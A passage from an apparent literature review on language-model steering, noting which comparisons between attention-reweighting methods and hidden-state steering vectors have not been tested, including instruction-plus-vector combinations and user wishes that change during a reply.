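| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | PSR, HyperSteer, FLAS |

None of these studies compares attention reweighting with the best hidden-state methods. They test InstABoost only against simple vectors, and they do not test DIRECTER against any vectors. They also do not compare SKOP, PSR or FLAS with attention reweighting.

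The studies also don't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the steering. Guardieiro and colleagues compared an emphasised instruction with a vector, but not with the same instruction plus a vector. That combination could perform well, since Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian found that a matching instruction let them shift a summary's sentiment with a much weaker vector.

Finally, in the main tests the user has a single wish that stays the same throughout the reply. Luo and colleagues lengthened the prompt and Yang and colleagues changed its language, but neither changed the wish partway through. Kang and Kim's objection is about such changes, and no direct comparison has tested either family of methods on them.
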